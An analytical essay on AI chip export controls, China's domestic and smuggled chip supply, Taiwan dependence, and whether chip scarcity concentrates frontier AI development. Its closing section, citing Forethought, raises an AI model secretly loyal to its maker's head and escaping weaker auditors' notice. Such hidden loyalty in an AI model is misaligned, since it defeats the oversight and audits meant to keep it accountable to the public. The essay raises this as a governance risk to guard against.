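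The November 2026 rule is meant to close a gap in the earlier ones, which let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not import. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. Rhodium Group converts this to about 760 H100s, which would take ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

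The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so American cloud companies can build there more easily than local ones.

The checks on foundries address another route, which is buying wafers through another company. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC this way in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Foundries and packagers must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show it when their customer isn't an approved designer.

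### China's separate production chain

TSMC made many of the processor dies in Huawei's 2025 chips, but Huawei's newer chips depend mostly on SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship of 2026, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

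Yield is another weakness. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor work. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's 2025 flagship and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 950. Spare cores raise real yields, but the calculation shows why Huawei chose smaller dies.

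SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, about eight months compared with about three, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Wafers that SMIC starts after April therefore don't become finished chips until the following year.

Even so, the scarcest input for Chinese AI chips is HBM, not processor wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

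Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their memory comes from several places:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
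| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

About 43 percent of this computing power depends on foreign memory that Huawei cannot legally replace. The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100e.

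Epoch AI reports that Huawei made about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, but only about 3 percent of the computing power sold in the last quarter of that year. It expects Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, which it estimates at 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output would rise to 12–18 million H100e in 2030.

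Huawei is trying to compensate by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's cabinets, and it plans systems of 8,192. But chips far apart in a large network can exchange data only slowly, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

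### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China. Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of those two points.

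To estimate how many smuggled chips leave the supply chain, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and journalists have reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported far more chips than are in its data centres. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter gives more than 1.1 million, but some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI adjusts for both possibilities and arrives at a median estimate of 530,000.

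For sales inside China, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Based on press reports, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. The final estimate combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first because indictments contain specific quantities.

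The two agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what investigators miss. The quarter, for instance, is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI based part of its model on that work. Trade records are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

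### How many developers China's supply could support

China's supply in 2026 consists of domestic chips, smuggled chips and legal imports. Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic compute, so its 880,000 H100e imply a domestic total of about 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025, with a range of 190,000 to 1.3 million. The calculation assumes the same amount for 2026.

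China probably imports few AI chips legally. Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its November 2026 forecast, according to secwatch.observer, as it had in August. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export to China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The calculation sets legal imports at zero. Every 100,000 H200s imported would add 100,000 H100e.

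The high case assumes that Huawei's output reaches 6 percent of Nvidia's, the top of Epoch AI's range. As in the global calculation, frontier developers get half of the supply.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.2 million | 0.5 million | 1.3 million |
| Total supply, H100e | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 3.0 million |
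| Developers adding as much as OpenAI (5 million) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Developers adding one site the size of Colossus 2 (1.4 million) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Developers adding as much as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 (0.62 million) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Even if one Chinese company received every chip in the central case, it would add only a third as much compute as OpenAI. Yet several Chinese companies release models that are only months behind the best American ones, and these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If China's chips worked as well as H100s, half of its central supply would be enough for about 100 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Chinese developers also have less business to serve. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The shortage therefore limits their experiments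 and the number of users they can serve more than their ability to train one good model.

Renting chips abroad has eased China's shortage. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese companies rented 5 percent of those (an invented share), they could use 450,000 H100e, about as much as a year of smuggling provides. The November 2026 rule could remove much of this supply, depending on how many licences the US government grants.

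### Dependence on Taiwan

China's domestic chips make up about 3 percent of the AI computing power produced in 2026, and TSMC makes nearly all the rest, mostly in Taiwan. A war, blockade or earthquake that shut TSMC's Taiwanese factories would halt most of the world's AI chip production. Chips already in data centres would keep running, but if cumulative sales reached 50–55 million H100e by the end of 2026 and production then stopped for a year, the world would end 2027 with about 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have.

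Factories outside Taiwan would at first replace only part of the lost output. TSMC's new 3-nanometre factory in Arizona should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and the one in Japan in 2028. Chips also need packaging, and the scarcest step limits output. If plants outside Taiwan could supply 20 percent of the necessary wafers but only 5 percent of the packaging (invented figures), world output would fall by 95 percent. Intel and other packagers could take on some of the work, but they would need time to adapt their methods to each chip.

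A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would do damage well beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that it would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Although China makes some of its own AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy.

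### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters argue that the controls preserve a large American lead in compute. The tool controls have been especially effective. The think tank ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen, who found that these controls held SMIC's 7-nanometre production to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, although the company had planned for hundreds of thousands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, they would provide only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Since TSMC cannot meet demand, the controls also leave more chips for everyone else. If Chinese companies bought 2 million H100e of 2026 production, other buyers would have about 6 percent fewer.

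Opponents reply that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to make their software work on Huawei's, and Epoch AI thinks the problems they find could help Huawei improve its software and future chips. Selling them American chips might slow this down. IFP, a US think tank that favours the controls, doubts it, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand and the Chinese government can reserve customers for it anyway. Huawei's admission that it is short of supply and China's decision to restrict H20 imports support IFP's argument about Huawei's sales for now. But that argument does not address software, because developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to make their software work on Huawei's.

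Some chips also reach China despite the controls, and tighter controls make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the roughly three months when the H20 was restricted. But smuggled chips cost more than legal ones and are harder to obtain in large numbers, so the controls still reduce China's supply.

The most serious objection is the risk of war. Many people believe the world's need for Taiwanese chips discourages China from attacking the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Lawfare suggests that cutting China off from the most advanced of these chips could weaken that protection, because China would have less to lose. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* raises the possibility that Chinese leaders expect a war to hurt the American economy more than their own. Epoch AI's finding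 that China is more exposed than the United States is evidence against that expectation, since China still depends on imported chips for many uses besides AI. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government deciding whether to go to war may care more about relative military and AI power than about economic losses.

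## Whether chip scarcity reduces the number of frontier developers

By the count below, the number of frontier developers has risen during the chip shortage, from two in 2023 to three or four in 2026. Three years is a short record, though, and each premise of the argument that scarcity will eventually leave fewer developers is partly true.

### The argument for concentration

The argument is that the compute frontier developers need grows faster than the supply, and scarce chips go to the buyers that can commit the most money for the longest time. A few rich developers would therefore take a growing share of the chips. Because a model's capability depends on the compute behind it, developers with much less compute would fall behind and drop out.

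Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect fewer frontier projects in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, but their first reason is rising costs, not scarce chips. They give two further reasons that would apply even if chips were plentiful. The first project to automate AI research might get far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge projects into one to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states.

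### Natural monopoly and physical scarcity

Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, then however two firms divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

A railway is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second track to carry the same passengers. An AI developer likewise has to do its research and train its model only once, however many customers it has. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each.

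Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a high fixed cost matters only in relation to the size of the market. They describe a developer that spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on serving users, and earns more than $10 billion. On those figures, if a second company repeated the training, the industry's total cost would rise by 17 percent, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

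This example understates the fixed cost because it leaves out research. About half of a leading developer's compute goes to research and training. If one developer spends $5 billion on research and training and $5 billion on serving every user, two developers splitting the same users spend $15 billion together instead of $10 billion. That 50 percent increase is a much stronger reason to expect monopoly, although a fast-growing industry may be able to afford it for years.

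Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the chip market out of their analysis, so they answer the argument about money but not the one about physical supply. A company that raises enough money can buy chips at the going price and become a frontier developer, unless chip supply is the limit, in which case it has to outbid another buyer. The number of frontier developers can still rise if that buyer was running an advertising system, but it stays the same if the buyer was another frontier developer. The supply in 2026 is enough for about three developers growing as fast as OpenAI, or more if they grow less, so physical supply doesn't push the number towards one either.

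A chip shortage can work against monopoly. Serving more users takes more chips, so a leading developer that cannot get enough has to raise its prices or turn customers away, and competitors with spare capacity can take those customers. Something similar has happened among cloud companies. The OECD's background note *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) reports that several small data-centre operators won large orders because AI developers wanted as much supply as they could find.

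### How far capability depends on compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. To measure how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the models were scored on overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

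The team then combined these capabilities with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $140 million would therefore take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $23 million a year later.

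Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year but finds 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It counts later training stages as well as the first, and looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look efficient by comparison.

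The table shows how much training compute a follower needs, as a share of what the leader used, to match the leader's model after a delay.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 58% | 33% |
| 6 times | 41% | 17% |
| 16 times | 25% | 6% |
| 60 times | 13% | 2% |

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that recent growth in model capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. This is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less compute to train than outsiders had assumed.

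Goldstein and Salib give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a cheap follower. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model than GPT-4 but slightly behind OpenAI's best at the time, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that once DeepSeek had published its methods, others could train a similar model for about the same price.

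A follower can also use distillation, in which it collects a leader's model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the compute the follower would need to find good answers by itself. But if leaders keep their best models private for longer, as Forethought expects once these become more dangerous, the follower can copy only older ones.

Open-weight models make catching up even easier, because a follower can continue training one instead of starting from scratch. Goldstein and Salib judge that open-weight developers consistently trail the frontier by about six months. A company can therefore have a good model without a large fleet of chips, though not one that matches the current frontier.

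### Why efficiency does not remove the need for chips

Leaders benefit from the same efficiency gains as followers. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both become six times as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. Better algorithms quickly reduce the cost of matching last year's frontier systems, but they do not enable the follower to match this year's.

A rough calculation shows how far behind a shortage of compute leaves a developer. If both companies use equally good methods, then

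lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(g × e)

where g is the yearly growth in the leader's training compute and e is the yearly gain in efficiency. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, puts the growth in frontier models' compute at 4.1-fold a year. With that figure and a sixfold efficiency gain, a developer with a third of the leader's training compute is about four months behind, and one with a tenth is about nine months behind. If the leader's training compute has stopped growing, the lags are about seven and 15 months.

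The lag stays the same as long as the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's does. But if the leader quadruples its compute each year while the follower only doubles, the follower falls about two and a half months further behind every year. On these figures, a chip shortage would gradually push a developer away from the frontier, and whether it still counted as a frontier developer would depend on how large a lag we allow.

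The calculation assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone at once. In practice developers have to discover many of them, and that takes chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer with as many good researchers as the leader but a third of the research compute would progress 61 percent as fast, or 35 percent as fast with a tenth of the compute. These percentages depend on the exponents, which are only one plausible choice. Published research and staff who change employers also spread some discoveries to slower companies.

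In this model, chips matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because AI labour also runs on chips. If AI did all the research, and labour grew in proportion to compute, a developer with a third of the compute would progress a third as fast. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite his finding about algorithms.

Some algorithms also work better at a larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such algorithms mainly put much smaller developers at a disadvantage, and they should matter less between two companies that both train at 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

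### Whether needs outgrow supply

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and if this continued they would eventually exhaust the supply. But they buy chips partly to serve hundreds of millions of users, and a competitor with fewer users needs fewer chips.

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an industry shift towards lower up-front costs and higher operating costs. This makes it easier to start small, because operating costs rise with the number of customers, who also bring in revenue. A chip shortage would then limit a small developer's sales before it forced the company out of frontier development.

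That protection is limited, because a developer that cannot serve more users earns less and has less to spend on research. The need for research compute also depends on what competitors have. If each of three leaders doubles its experiments, a fourth developer needs more chips to avoid falling further behind, even if its own users and methods have not changed. The premise that chip needs grow faster than supply therefore holds for a race between the largest developers, but is much weaker as a claim about the minimum needed to stay close to them.

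### Chips as a barrier to entry

Large buyers have an advantage in getting scarce chips because they order early, sign long contracts and have good credit. Nvidia's interest in having many customers only partly offsets this advantage. Competition authorities worry that a shortage gives whoever controls the supply a further advantage.

According to the OECD's 2025 note, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have more than 80 percent of the market in their part of the supply chain, and the three largest cloud companies together have more than 60 percent of theirs. The note warns that during a shortage, powerful companies could hoard chips or supply their own projects and partners first.

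There is some evidence that shortages have already held companies back. An investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cited by the OECD, found that the supply of AI chips had fallen short of demand for three years. A late delivery from Nvidia in 2024 was a key reason one cloud company expected less AI revenue in 2025. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect other companies' access to computing resources. By November 2025, however, no authority had completed an enforcement case directly about AI infrastructure.

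Opinions differ on how much of a barrier chips are. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, call compute the most significant bottleneck. CERRE concludes that several barriers have turned out to be less serious than the authorities feared. Both can be right, because the hardest input to obtain may not keep every newcomer out.

An OECD policy brief from June 2026 supports this reading. It counts 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It finds that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that they usually kept that position for only a few months. But many of the eight qualify because their models are cheap, so this is not a count of frontier developers. The brief still predicts that the risks to competition will grow, partly because of preferential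 partnerships with chip suppliers and cloud companies.

### Counting the frontier developers

The table uses the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. It counts a developer in a given year if, at some time that year, one of its released models was within 0.2 points of the best model then available. The best scores on the scale rose by about 0.55 points a year, so 0.2 points is about four months of progress. Their list of example scores contains no Google models and ends in 2025, so some entries in the table rely on other assessments.

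| Year | Developers at the frontier | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 | GPT-4 scored 1.60 and Claude 2.0 scored 1.40 |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, probably Google DeepMind, perhaps Meta | 2–4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June, when GPT-4o scored 1.77 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | 4 | GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Grok 4 scored 2.51; Google was also within about 0.2 |
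| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, perhaps SpaceXAI | 3–4 | Goldstein and Salib's assessment |

The number of frontier developers depends on the criterion. Including those up to six or seven months behind the frontier would add several open-weight developers, most of them Chinese. A stricter criterion would include only developers that have led on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to Forethought, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by April 2025. A single score also doesn't show how developers specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, but worse on a test that used images. Google's models did better than predicted on the image test.

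Even with these uncertainties, there is little evidence that the number of frontier developers is already falling. The clearest example of a new entrant is xAI, which was founded in 2023, had a model close to the best by 2025, and then merged into SpaceX. Inflection AI, an American start-up, effectively stopped trying to compete at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Meta fell behind but has been spending heavily to catch up.

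Competition among the remaining developers also looks strong. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in January 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Companies with secure monopolies would have had little reason to cut prices so quickly.

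### Chips, talent or revenue

Reaching the frontier seems to depend on more than chips. At the end of 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs probably had more compute than SpaceXAI, whose models had come closer to the frontier that year. Meta as a whole owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented. Meta responded to falling behind by offering leading researchers enormous pay packages, which suggests that it thought it lacked people.

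The rise of xAI is better evidence for the importance of chips. The company built one of the world's largest data centres within a year or so of its founding, and it apparently made up for weaker methods by using more compute. But its founder could raise billions of dollars, so the case shows that a well-funded developer could still buy large numbers of chips in 2024, not that a shortage of chips kept other developers out.

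Anthropic's revenue grew before its supply of chips did. Its cloud bill in both 2024 and 2025 was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, but it stayed close to the frontier. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it signed a series of large compute deals, including the one for Colossus 1 with SpaceX, which had the chips but fewer customers than Anthropic.

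Talent and revenue therefore explain the changes up to 2026 better than chip supply does. Scarcity matters mostly because it makes a revenue advantage harder to overcome. A competitor with a good new idea can raise money and build a fleet of chips while they are plentiful, but it has to wait or pay much higher rents when the leaders have reserved most of the next two years' production. The record up to 2026 provides little evidence about such a shortage, because frontier developers could still take chips from other users throughout that period.

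### Oversight and power

If the number of frontier developers falls, governments may find them easier to oversee, because a regulator can assign more staff to each developer when it has three to inspect rather than thirty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is a practical target for regulation because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count the chips in them, suppliers can refuse to sell to a developer that breaks the rules, and only a few companies make the chips.

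A small group of developers can also agree on limits more easily. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, though he sees drawbacks in the measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Such commitments from three developers could cover nearly the whole frontier in 2026, but commitments from eight would be harder to negotiate and check.

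Efficiency gains limit how long this advantage lasts. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which many more companies could afford. Close supervision of the largest developers would give governments time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but would not permanently confine that capability to a few companies.

Forethought fears that executives at one of those few companies could seize power in the meantime, because a developer with a long lead might have far better tools than anyone else for hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy. Outsiders would also have trouble checking its systems. An AI model could be secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it, and auditors with much weaker AI might not notice. If one company supplied the AI for most of a country's weapons, a hidden loyalty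 could affect all of them at once.

Having several developers reduces these risks but does not eliminate them, because each company's leaders could still misuse its systems. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with auditors, several parts of government and other independent groups, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one project. Buying from more than one project works only if more than one can build competitive systems.

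Having fewer developers helps oversight mostly when a large number falls to a handful. A drop from eight to three, for example, would make inspection and agreement much easier, and the remaining competitors could still examine one another's claims. The danger Forethought describes is greatest when a handful falls to one. Going from three to one would save a regulator little work and leave no other company with AI good enough to check the remaining developer's.
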